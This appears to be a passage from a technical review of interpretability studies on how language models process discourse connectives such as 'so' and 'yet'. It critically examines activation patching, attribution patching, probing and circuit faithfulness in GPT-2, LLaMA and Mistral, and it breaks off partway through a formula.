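Miao and Kan worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that was not trained to follow instructions. It often produced irrelevant text when given the CuDR prompt, so they first taught it the format by training it to choose the real continuation of a newspaper passage over a mismatched one. They then trained it on CuDR, using half of the Penn pairs (roughly 5,900) and keeping the rest for the experiments.

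| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Logit difference, original | Logit difference, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After format training | 0.46 | 0.58 | −0.61 | 2.01 |
| After CuDR training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 7.07 | 6.59 |

The logit differences here are the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. After format training, $b - w$ is only 0.04, so the connective had almost no consistent effect on the model's choices. After CuDR training, it is 0.60, so the share of pairs with both answers right must lie between 60% and 80%, though Miao and Kan don't report that share.

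Miao and Kan take the higher score on swapped prompts after format training (0.58 against 0.46) as a sign that the generated endings are easier to interpret. A general preference for generated text would produce the same pattern, and the logit differences suggest this explanation. Even after the original connective, the average difference was −0.61, meaning the model preferred the generated ending. Swapping the connective strengthened this preference by 1.40, from 0.61 to 2.01. After CuDR training, the swap moved the average difference by 13.66. The format-trained model may therefore have been slightly sensitive to connectives, but nearly all of the effect that Miao and Kan later traced appeared during the last round of training.

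The trained model still gets one or both members wrong in at least 20% of pairs, and perhaps as many as 40%. Miao and Kan keep these pairs when they look for circuits, so that the sample reflects the whole task. Bhattacharyya and Wein patch only the examples that their model answers correctly, which gives a cleaner signal but could make a mechanism look more general than it is. A more informative approach would be to analyze pairs with both answers right separately from pairs where the model gives the same ending twice. An edge that is equally important in both groups is probably not what makes the model follow the connective.

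### What the tuning does to the claim

Miao and Kan's title is about how language models understand discourse relations, but their circuits come from a model whose choices were close to chance until they trained it on the task. The circuits may therefore reflect a skill that the training created.

One reasonable defence of the tuning is that CuDR training mostly connected what GPT-2 had already learned to a new way of answering. GPT-2 had seen "so" and "because" many times in ordinary text, and it may have learned how they work without being able to apply this to two options listed in a prompt. But the format training was supposed to make this connection already, and accuracy remained near chance. The format training may have been incomplete, since matching a passage with its real continuation doesn't require attention to the connective.

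The training may only have taught the model which kinds of ending go with which of 13 connectives. The training and test pairs use the same connectives, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings in both, so shortcuts learned in training would also work on the test. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger warned in 2021 that fine-tuned models could rely on shallow cues, just as pre-trained ones do.

Accuracy by relation also suggests that the model did not simply follow the best connective-only rule. That rule would get 90% of prompts right for each of the relations whose original connectives are "and", "in short" and "while", but Miao and Kan report accuracy above 90% only for "and". They attribute this high accuracy to conjunction being an easy, default relation.

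Several experiments could help distinguish what the model learned in CuDR training from what it already knew. The simplest is to leave some connectives out of the training. If a model trained with "so" and "however" also chooses correctly after "therefore" and "nevertheless", it must be using prior knowledge of those words. Researchers could also train a second copy of GPT-2 on data in which "so" and "however" swap roles. If this copy learns just as quickly as the first, prior knowledge of the two words contributed little. A third experiment is to patch the same edges in the model before CuDR training, to see whether they already carried a weaker version of the effect.

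Until someone runs such tests, the safest claim is that GPT-2 can learn through tuning to choose endings based on the connective, and that the circuits show where the tuned model does this. Saying that language models process connectives this way in ordinary text would be a much stronger claim.

### Models that already do the task

Bhattacharyya and Wein avoid most of this problem because their models could already choose between "able" and "unable" before the experiment began. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct had general training in following instructions, but the researchers did not train them on this task. With no worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer) with recall (what share of the cases that need that answer it finds).

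Mistral's 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always said "able" on a balanced set would have an F1 of 0.67 for that word. Bhattacharyya and Wein don't say whether they averaged F1 over both words or how often the models got both members of a pair right.

Pair scoring would also help expose a pattern in LLaMA's mistakes on sentences with favourable verbs. The model tended to output "able" instead of "unable" when the sentence lacked "not", and to make the opposite mistake when "not" was present. This suggests that "not" makes the model more likely to output "unable", somewhat independently of the connective. In "John did not study hard, yet he was able to pass", this effect would produce the wrong word, and the model would output "unable" after both "so" and "yet".

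Worked examples in the prompt can reintroduce a mild form of the tuning problem. Most of the experiments used four examples, although LLaMA did better overall with none. Its answers were all correct when the examples and the test sentence either all contained "not" or all lacked it. A model that benefits this much from matching examples may be copying their pattern, so the runs without examples are better evidence of what it could already do.

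### Information that the answers do not show

A model can also fail this kind of test even though it holds the relevant information. Ding and Zhang (2026) describe this for questions about cause in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They asked models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to reason from premises that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such items, the models gave the right yes or no only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, on items that agree with common sense. On the 80 contrary items, the probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time for every model.

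The form of the question also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The two questions are not quite equivalent, because choosing a direction doesn't require deciding whether there is any causal link.

The evidence for hidden knowledge is weaker than the 97% suggests. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label their probe learned was partly confounded with the question's format, and that a probe trained on one wording often does poorly on another. They rely instead on a more carefully controlled set of items. But Qwen2.5-14B's answers to those items were also all correct, so they support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between it and the model's answers. When Ding and Zhang changed only the internal value along the probe's direction, the models' answers hardly changed.

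Even so, the possibility matters for connectives. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) asked GPT-5-mini to identify the meaning of "otherwise" in 294 passages. It was right 36% of the time when they gave only the names of the possible meanings, and 72% when they added definitions and examples. Presumably much of the difficulty was in understanding the labels. The failure on concession in *WUGNECTIVES* is harder to attribute to format, because the causal items use the same yes-or-no questions about the same invented words and most models did better on them.

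Researchers still need the behavioural check, because if information about the connective never affects the answer, there is no circuit for choosing the ending. But they should try more than one way of asking before they conclude that a model lacks the skill or start to train it. With GPT-2, they could drop the instruction and the list of options, give the untuned model "Bob is hungry, but", and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two endings. Its original training prepared it for this task, and Miao and Kan do not report trying it.

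## Finding the layers and positions where the connective takes effect

The two sentences in each pair differ only in the connective, "so" or "yet", and the model answers several words later. The connective's effect has to travel from that word to the end of the prompt. Activation patching shows which layers and positions it passes through.

### Patching one value

Take "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet". The model reads the whole sentence, including the gap, and then answers "able" or "unable". Bhattacharyya and Wein call the run they alter the base and the run they copy from the source. With the "so" sentence as the base, the procedure has four steps:

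1. Run the model on the "so" sentence and record the logit difference, here the logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable".
2. Run it on the "yet" sentence, record the logit difference, and save the internal values.
3. Run it on the "so" sentence again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the value with the saved one from the "yet" run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
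4. Record the new logit difference.

The normalised logit difference (NLD) is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is +3 in the "so" run, −2 in the "yet" run and +1 after the patch. The NLD is then (1 − 3)/(−2 − 3) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the model's preference, and 1 means the preference matches the "yet" run. A negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for the original answer, and a value above 1 means it pushed the preference beyond that of the "yet" run.

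An NLD of 0.4 doesn't change the answer in this example, because "able" is still ahead by 1. Changing it would take an NLD above 0.6. If "yet" were the base instead, anything above 0.4 would be enough.

A patch can also raise the NLD by disrupting the model's computation. If it erased the model's preference, the logit difference would be 0 and the NLD would be 0.6, even though the patch had carried no information about "yet". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and recommend also looking at the two logits separately.

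They also stress that patching only traces the difference between the two texts. Both texts here contain "John studied hard", so a head that responds to studying as favourable does the same thing in both runs, and patching won't detect it even if the answer depends on it.

The effect of a patch also depends on its direction, so researchers who patch in only one direction can miss parts of the mechanism. Suppose the model answers "unable" only when two heads both signal a reversal. Copying one head's value from the "yet" run into the "so" run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still signals "so". Copying one head's value from the "so" run into the "yet" run removes the "unable" answer. If either head were sufficient alone, the pattern would be the opposite.

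### What the design settles in advance

Some results of this experiment follow from how a transformer works, whatever the model has learned. If researchers patch the whole residual stream at one position, the NLD at the two ends of the model has to be:

| Position | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | 1 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 |

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the connective, so replacing its value there turns the "so" run into the "yet" run. Replacing it after the last layer has no effect on the answer, because it can no longer affect other positions. At the last token, replacing the value has no effect before the first layer, because both runs start with the same value there. After the last layer, it produces the "yet" run's answer, because that position alone determines the answer.

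The experiment can therefore only show the depth at which the values change. If the connective's value stops mattering well before the last token's value starts to matter, the words in between must carry the information through the layers between those two points.

### Choosing where to patch

Bhattacharyya and Wein chose their positions using SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributed to the model's output by measuring how the output changes when different combinations of tokens are hidden. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, "so" pushed the answer towards "able" after a favourable verb and towards "unable" after an unfavourable one, while "yet" did the opposite. The model was therefore not simply matching "so" with "able".

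They also compared the credit given to the verb across the eight combinations of verb, "not" and connective. It differed significantly in 23 of the 28 pairs. In three of the other five, the two kinds of sentence had opposite right answers, so the verb's credit doesn't consistently follow the answer. The dataset is small, so I wouldn't read much into individual comparisons.

Because of these results, they patched at the connective. They also patched at the last token, because earlier work suggested that it holds information about the whole sentence.

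These two positions leave out the punctuation and the words between them, both of which may matter. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models store a summary of a clause's sentiment at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. In one experiment, patching a whole phrase reduced the logit difference by 75%, and patching only the values at its commas reduced it by 37%. The comma after "John studied hard" could hold a similar summary.

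### Patching results in LLaMA

Bhattacharyya and Wein patched the attention output, the MLP output, and the output of the whole block in each layer. They also ran the experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the layer numbers they discuss are for LLaMA. Both models have 32 layers.

| Value patched | At the connective | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Changes the answer in some early to middle layers | Changes the answer in some later middle layers |
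| MLP output | Little effect | Little effect |
| Block output | Changes the answer in early to middle layers | Little effect in lower layers, then the answer flips around layer 15 |

They conclude that early and middle layers encode the connective's meaning, middle layers combine it with the rest of the sentence, and higher layers mostly pass the decision on.

The first part of this is plausible, but the block results alone don't establish it. Patches at the connective must work in the earliest layers and fail in the last ones, even if that position only ever stores the word's identity. The attention results are more informative because a patch to one layer's attention output leaves the original "so" in the residual stream. If the answer still changes, later components must depend on what attention added at that position, though this could be little more than a copy of the word.

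Bhattacharyya and Wein write that swapping the activations of higher layers can't reverse the output. This fits the attention outputs, and it suggests that no single late attention layer adds much new information about the connective. But it can't be true of the block output at the last token if "block output" means the whole residual stream, as it usually does, because a patch there after the final layer replaces everything the answer depends on.

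The flip around layer 15 may also be more gradual than it looks. Bhattacharyya and Wein define the NLD, but their patching plots show changes in probability. Suppose the logit differences in the two runs are +8 and −8. As the NLD rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of "able" (counting only the two answers) falls from 83% to 17%. A fifth of the total change in the logit difference thus produces about two-thirds of the total change in probability, so several layers that contribute equally can look like one decisive layer.

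Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend avoiding probability for another reason. If the probability of an answer is already close to zero, a component that lowers it further has almost no visible effect. In GPT-2 small, they missed a head known to work against the right answer when they used probability, but detected it with the logit difference.

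The weak MLP results don't rule out a role for MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately. On a task about facts, the joint patch had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large. Several MLP layers in LLaMA might likewise process the connective together, with no single layer making much difference. As far as I can tell, nobody has tried joint patching on these sentences.

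### Layers that favour one answer

Bhattacharyya and Wein also measured how far each layer's output points towards one of the two answers. Each possible answer has a vector of weights that turns the final residual stream into its logit. Ignoring a final rescaling step, subtracting the vector for "unable" from the vector for "able" gives a direction $d$, and the dot product

$$h \cdot d = (w_{\text{able}} - w_{\text{unable}}) \cdot h$$

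shows how much an output $h$ would raise "able" over "unable" if it went straight to the end of the model.

The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whichever answer was right, while those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly favoured "able". A constant bias like this has little to do with discourse relations. Patching alone would not reveal it, because it is present in both runs and so cancels out of the NLD.

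The early layers on this list are harder to interpret than the late ones because later layers read an early layer's output and may transform or remove it. An early layer's direct effect on the answer can therefore be quite different from its total effect.

Among sentences with a favourable verb and the answer "able", the scores for layers 3 and 5 fell into two clusters, one from sentences with "so" and no negation and the other from sentences with both "not" and "yet". These layers' outputs still reflected which cues led to "able", so the model had probably not finished combining the cues at that depth.

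### What the probes could read

Bhattacharyya and Wein trained logistic regression probes on each of LLaMA's 1,024 attention heads, at the connective and at the last token. The probes had to recover three properties:

- the answer, "able" or "unable"
- whether the verb in Arg1 is favourable ("studied") or unfavourable ("breaks")
- whether Arg1 as a whole is favourable once "not" is taken into account

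At the connective, the best heads for the answer were mostly in layers 8 to 16, but heads 12 and 20 in layer 3 were already nearly perfect. Heads in about layers 5 to 15 did well on both kinds of sentiment. At the last token, most heads after layer 11 had high accuracy for the answer, and several in layers 13 and 14 were nearly perfect.

The layer 3 result is surprising if the probes saw a balanced mix of all eight sentence types. In that case, a linear probe couldn't work out the answer from separate signals for verb, negation and connective, so the model must have combined them by layer 3. But if the probes saw only sentences with favourable verbs and no "not", where the connective alone determines the answer, a head that only copies the connective would be enough for a perfect score. Bhattacharyya and Wein don't report the mix of sentences used for the answer probe, but I think the second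 explanation is more likely.

The dataset is also very small for this many probes, with 130 items for training and 30 for testing. Each head in LLaMA outputs 128 numbers per token, which is enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 130 items, including a random one, so only the 30 test items count as evidence. Even a perfect score on those is compatible with a true accuracy of about 88%. If none of the 1,024 heads carried any information about the labels, around 50 would still get at least 20 of the 30 right by chance. The near-perfect heads are too accurate to be explained this way, but a map of moderately accurate heads is not very reliable.

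Even with a larger test set, a probe can learn things about the dataset that have nothing to do with the property of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed checking for this by training a second probe on arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For verb sentiment, researchers could assign each verb a random label and keep it the same in training and testing. A probe that did almost as well on these labels would probably be recognising individual verbs. Bhattacharyya and Wein report no such control.

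A further complication for the answer probe is that, with the verb held fixed, the answer is an "exclusive or" (XOR) of negation and connective, so it changes when either one changes and stays the same when both do. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses earlier evidence that models often contain readable XORs of their input features. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" might pick up such a combination instead of the connective, and would then give wrong answers when "not" appeared. In the paper's small network, reading out the XOR takes larger weights than reading out a plain feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to prefer the plain feature. Training on sentences without "not" and testing on sentences with it would show what LLaMA's probes had learned.

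### Relation or polarity

All of these results are compatible with the polarity switch, in which the model works out whether Arg1 is favourable and then keeps or reverses that value depending on the connective. The probes found Arg1's value at the connective, and the answer in roughly the same layers. The switch needs both, but the layers overlap too much to show that one comes before the other.

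The most useful evidence is an experiment that Bhattacharyya and Wein mention only briefly. They also patched between sentences that differ in negation, such as "John studied hard, so" (able) and "John did not study hard, so" (unable), and observed similar patterns. Both sentences have the same connective and discourse relation, so a value that represented only the word "so" or only the relation of result would be the same in both runs, and copying it would have no effect.

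If patching at "so" still changes the answer, that position must hold more than the word itself, either Arg1's polarity or the answer that follows from it. Much of what the patches move may therefore be polarity. The interesting patches for discourse relations are those that work when the connective changes but fail when only the negation changes. Bhattacharyya and Wein don't break down their results this way, though they appear to have the data to do it.

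The depth at which a connective takes effect doesn't show that the model is computing a discourse relation either. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which contain no discourse relation in the sense used here. In Llama-3.1-8B, early attention layers moved information about "not" to the word it negates, where a probe could read it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then brought a representation of the negated concept to the last token. For instance, "not gas" raised the score of "solid". Disabling attention in those layers at the last token sharply reduced accuracy. Mistral-7B relied on its middle layers in the same way.

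Plain negation takes effect at layer 14, only one layer earlier than "so" and "yet" do in a model of the same family and depth. This may be because the connective and "not" share a mechanism for reversing polarity, or because these models bring all kinds of information to the last token in their middle layers. Patching both kinds of sentence in the same model, head by head, would help to distinguish these explanations. In the much shallower GPT-2, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) located the strongest effect of negation around layers 4 and 5, with a few heads responsible for most of it.

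More analysis of the existing sentences can't settle whether the model represents a relation, because they contain only one connective for each relation.

### An earlier study of causal sentences

In an earlier paper, *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) looked for causal reasoning in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Their first experiment used sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". For each head, they calculated the share of its total attention in the sentence that was between the words of the cause and the words of the effect. The heads with the highest shares were mostly in the first two or three layers. Heads that attended to "because" or "so" were more spread out across the layers.

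Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early layers detect the syntax of causal sentences, but the evidence is weak. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all previous words would also have a high share in any sentence with two clauses. They wrote matching sentences with "and" in place of "because" but don't report how the shares compare. The experiment also didn't test whether the attention affects what the model predicts.

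Their second experiment used activation patching on about 31,000 sentences from five templates, such as "Mary went to the [LOCATION] so she wants to [ACTION]". They replaced a location, object or action so that the sentence no longer made sense, then patched activations between the sensible and nonsensical versions. Head 2 in layer 11, head 0 in layer 10 and head 8 in layer 8 stood out in most templates.

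Since the connective is the same in both versions, these heads respond to the changed content word. They might link a shop with buying and a pool with swimming just as strongly if the sentence had "and" in place of "so". The experiment shows where GPT-2 detects that two events don't go together, which is part of understanding a causal sentence, but it doesn't show whether or where the connective makes a difference.

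### From a location to a function

Knowing where a patch works narrows the search from thousands of values to a few and rules out explanations in which those values play no part. But *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching identifies where information takes effect, and the component there may only be passing on what an earlier one computed.

Finding a property at an influential location doesn't show that the model uses it there either. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this on attention heads in three models, including the two that Bhattacharyya and Wein used. The tasks involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. For example, removing a group of heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its answers when adding clock times, and restoring the original output of the leading head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the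 damage. If those heads held the instruction "add", copying their values into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add.

The copied values raised the log-probability of addition's answer by 1.21, but values from another prompt with the same computation raised it by 1.34, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, though the tests covered only about half of the combinations of model and task. Quirke acknowledges that other components may hold a transferable instruction.

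A similar test would be easy to run with "so" and "yet". Researchers could copy the value at the connective in "John studied hard, yet he was ___" into "She breaks rules, so she was ___". The answer to both is "unable". If the value holds a finished answer, the model should still output "unable". If it holds an instruction to reverse whatever Arg1 suggests, the output should change to "able". A representation of concession would also produce "able", so that result would call for further tests with other connectives.

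## Scoring the connections and assembling a circuit

Patching a layer's output at "so" can show that the layer affects the answer, but not which later components use that output. A single attention head can pass information to hundreds of later heads, and perhaps only a few respond to it. Researchers patch individual edges (the connections between components) to find those few.

*How to do patching fast*, a post that introduces the AutoCircuit library, explains the difference between patching a head and patching an edge. If researchers replace a head's output, every later component receives the new value. If they replace it on one edge, only the component at the end of that edge does. Patching every edge that leaves a head is equivalent to patching the head.

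### Counting the edges

Miao and Kan traced GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and one MLP. Each component can receive input from every component before it. The initial residual stream also counts as a sender, and the final one as a receiver. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so no edges connect them, but each has an edge to that layer's MLP.

If the layers are numbered from 0, a head in layer $\ell$ has $1 + 17\ell$ incoming edges, and the MLP in that layer has 16 more.

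| Receiver | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | $\sum_{\ell=0}^{23} 16(1 + 17\ell)$ | 75,456 |
| MLP layers | $\sum_{\ell=0}^{23} (17 + 17\ell)$ | 5,100 |
| Final residual stream | $1 + 17 \times 24$ | 409 |
| Total | | 80,965 |

A circuit of 200 edges is then 0.25% of the model, close to the 0.2% that Miao and Kan report.

However, each head reads the residual stream three times, to compute its queries, keys and values. Counting these as separate inputs triples the first row and brings the total to 231,877, so the same 200 edges make up only 0.09%. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, which matches this formula only if the three inputs are counted separately. Miao and Kan seem to count them as one, since their edge names (such as "A19.9 → A21.1") don't distinguish between queries, keys and values. Percentages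 from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### From patching to a fast estimate

Let $L$ be the logit difference, here the original ending's logit minus the counterfactual ending's. Miao and Kan copy values from the original run into the counterfactual run, so the exact effect of patching edge $e$ is

$$g(e) = L(x_{\text{cf}} \mid \text{do}(E = e_{\text{ori}})) - L(x_{\text{cf}})$$

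The "do" means the researchers set the edge to its value from the original run and let the model compute the rest. A positive $g(e)$ means the patch moved the model towards the original ending.

Measuring this for every edge takes 80,965 forward passes for each pair of texts, or about 2.6 million for 32 pairs. Nanda proposed an estimate in *Attribution Patching* that takes much less compute. It treats the model as roughly linear around the run that researchers patch.

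Suppose the edge runs from component $u$ to component $v$. The input to $v$ is a sum that includes the output of $u$, so patching the edge adds the difference $\delta_u = z_u^{\text{ori}} - z_u^{\text{cf}}$ to that input. Now imagine adding it gradually. Let $F(\alpha)$ be the logit difference after adding a fraction $\alpha$ of $\delta_u$. The exact effect is $F(1) - F(0)$. Attribution patching replaces the curve between these points with its tangent at the start:

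$$g(e) = F(1) - F(0) \approx F'(0) = \delta_u^\top \nabla_v L(x_{\text{cf}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ describes how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the input to $v$ changes.

The estimate takes little compute because its two factors can be computed separately, one for each sender and one for each receiver. One forward pass on each text gives $\delta_u$ for all 409 senders, and one backward pass on the counterfactual text gives $\nabla_v L$ for every receiver. Each edge's score is then the dot product of these two stored vectors, summed over token positions, so scoring the edges requires no further runs of the model.

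Take an invented sender whose output has only two numbers, (0.7, 0.1) in the original run and (0.2, 0.3) in the counterfactual run. The difference is (0.5, −0.2), and three later components receive it:

| Receiver | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.5 × (−1) + (−0.2) × 1 = −0.7 |
| C | (2, 5) | 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × 5 = 0 |

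If the logit difference in the counterfactual run is −2, patching the edge to A should raise it to about −0.8. Patching the edge to B should lower it to about −2.7. C is sensitive to both numbers, but the two effects cancel, so the edge to C scores zero.

### Where the estimate fails

The tangent gives a poor estimate when the curve bends. Suppose the logit difference depends on an internal quantity $s$ through $4\tanh(s)$, which is steep around $s = 0$ and levels off towards −4 and 4. A patch that raises $s$ by 3 has the same true effect from either starting point below, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

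| Change in $s$ | True effect | Slope at the start × 3 | Average slope at five points × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3.98 | 12 | 3.98 |
| −3 to 0 | 3.98 | 0.12 | 3.98 |

In the second case, the circuit would probably omit an edge that matters. The problem is extreme when researchers measure the effect with KL divergence, which compares the patched model's output probabilities with the unpatched model's. Before the patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient and every edge's score are also zero. The logit difference avoids this problem.

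Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they interpret as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. But an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about the same if both sets of scores had equal spread. The scatter seems to be a bigger problem than any consistent overestimation.

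Even so, on two of three tasks, the estimates were better than a slower patching method at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. A rough score can be enough to separate a few important edges from thousands of irrelevant ones. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement with them is limited evidence.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points along the path. The last column of the table uses the midpoints of five equal steps. With so few points, the choice of points matters. Using one end of each step instead would give 2.8 or 5.2 for the second row, depending on which end. Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five different proportions and average the resulting gradients, which takes roughly five times as long.

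Blending the prompts changes every component at once, so the result is not exactly the average slope for patching one edge. This may be why the new scores improved on the old ones in only some respects. In GPT-2 small, they correlated better with exact patching on all six tasks, with correlations above 0.8, but their total error was not consistently smaller. Their highest-ranked edges also matched those from exact patching more closely only for roughly the top 50.

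Miao and Kan used the plain estimate. Blending would also be awkward for many of their pairs, because the two connectives differ in length, as "so" and "in other words" do.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature at the starting point and flag estimates for which this term is relatively large. In the $\tanh$ example, their method would flag the patch from −3, where the curvature term is three times the estimate. Adding that term once raises the estimate only from 0.12 to about 0.5, so they also describe a version that splits the patch into several smaller steps. Their method would not flag the patch from 0, where the estimate is three times too high, because the curvature there is zero. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their score is a tight guide only when the higher-order terms are small.

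Exact patching of the selected edges is a simpler check for a model as small as GPT-2 medium. Miao and Kan scored each relation in about a minute, which they say is roughly a thousand times faster than exact patching. At that rate, exact patching would take about 12 minutes per relation for the top 1,000 edges and about 17 hours for all edges. Checking only the top 1,000 would catch overestimates but not important edges that the estimate had missed. Miao and Kan don't report either check.

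### The CuDR recipe

For each relation, Miao and Kan sampled 32 pairs, averaged each edge's score across the pairs, ranked the edges by the absolute value of the average, and kept the top 1,000. They repeated each experiment five times with different samples and averaged the results. Bhattacharyya and Wein also ranked edges by absolute score for their "so" and "yet" sentences.

Ranking by absolute value includes edges that oppose the original ending. In the two-dimensional example, the edge to B would rank second with a score of −0.7, although patching it pushes the model further towards the counterfactual ending. Hanna and colleagues defend this choice. They expect that a circuit with only the highest positive scores would perform better but describe the model less completely, because it would leave out components that lower the model's performance.

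The drawback is that a list of edges without their signs doesn't show whether each edge supports or opposes the original ending. An edge could support that ending for one relation and oppose it for another, yet a count of shared edges would include it as agreement between the two.

The top-ranked edges also may not form connected paths. An edge into a head is of little use if the circuit has no edge out of that head. Hanna and colleagues remove such dead ends. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removed every edge from the plain method's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, partly because the method underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. Miao and Kan found the same edge missing from the top 30 edges of a newspaper-based circuit that failed on some Catan chat items. They treat this as a difference between the text collections, but it could also be an error in the estimate.

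Averaging also complicates the scores, because each relation has five swapped connectives and a sample of 32 pairs contains only about six for each. If an edge scores +2 when "however" replaces "so" and −2 when "because" does, and the two swaps are equally common, the scores cancel. Edges that matter for only one swap can still enter the circuit if their scores are high enough, so the "result" circuit may combine several mechanisms.

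Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this can happen without a visible loss of performance. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture. This circuit worked about as well on each task as a circuit made for that task alone. But 15% of its edges appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, with 28% in both. They suggest grouping examples with similar edge scores before averaging. For CuDR, an obvious first step would be to score each pair of connectives separately.

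### How a whole ending gets one score

The formula uses one number for each ending, but an ending such as "he goes to the canteen" has five words. Miao and Kan refer only to the logit of the answer. A score for the whole ending would be the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Miao and Kan used the AutoCircuit library, whose code works differently. AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* reads the logits from one slice of the output, normally the last position of the prompt. *Tensor ops* then averages the logits of the tokens listed as correct and subtracts the average for the wrong ones. If Miao and Kan listed every token of an ending, the score would measure how likely each of its words is to come next, regardless of their order. If they listed only the first token, the score would compare only the logits of "he" and "the". The second option better fits their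 description of a circuit as ending in the output probability of the next token.

In that case, the circuits explain how the model chooses a first word, which can be a poor proxy for how it chooses an ending. In one printed item, the original continuation begins with "The best thing" and the generated one begins with "the uncomfortable seating". A first-token score would compare "The" with "the", so the item would test capitalisation. Four of the 12 printed originals begin with a capital letter and none of the generated endings do, so the model could also use capitalisation to tell some of them apart.

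### Merging circuits into a hierarchy

Miao and Kan also merged the 13 relation circuits into circuits for broader categories, following the structure of the Penn labels. They don't state the merging rule, but the edge counts imply that a merged circuit keeps only the edges that all its component circuits share.

| Merged circuit | Relations | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 2 | 565 |
| Asynchronous (one event before the other) | 2 | 575 |
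| Comparison | 2 | 568 |
| Temporal | 3 | 405 |
| Expansion | 6 | 200 |
| All relations | 13 | 137 |

These overlaps are much larger than chance would produce. Two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about 12, and 13 random sets would almost certainly share none. However, the common circuit depends heavily on the cutoff, because an edge is excluded if it ranks 1,001st for just one relation.

The 137 common edges may also be unrelated to discourse. The tests for all 13 relations use the same tuned model, the same instruction and a choice between two listed options. Edges that pass the chosen option to the output would carry different values in the two runs whatever the relation, so they would score highly in every test. Miao and Kan could identify such edges by running the same procedure on a task with the same prompt format but no connective, such as choosing the option that mentions a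 given person.

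## Measuring how much of the behaviour a circuit restores

An edge's score estimates the effect of patching that edge alone. Patches can reinforce or cancel each other, so Miao and Kan also patch the top-ranked edges together and measure how far the model's preference moves from one ending towards the other. They report the result as a percentage called faithfulness.

### Two formulas

As when they score single edges, Miao and Kan copy values from the original run ("Bob is hungry, so") into the counterfactual run ("Bob is hungry, but"). Faithfulness is then

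$$F = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{patch}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta L = L(\text{Arg2}) - L(\text{Arg2}')$$

The numerator comes from the patched run and the denominator from the full model in the original run. A score of 0% means the patched model assigns both endings the same probability. Before patching, the model assigns a higher probability to "the canteen is closed", so the score starts negative.

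A common alternative subtracts a baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

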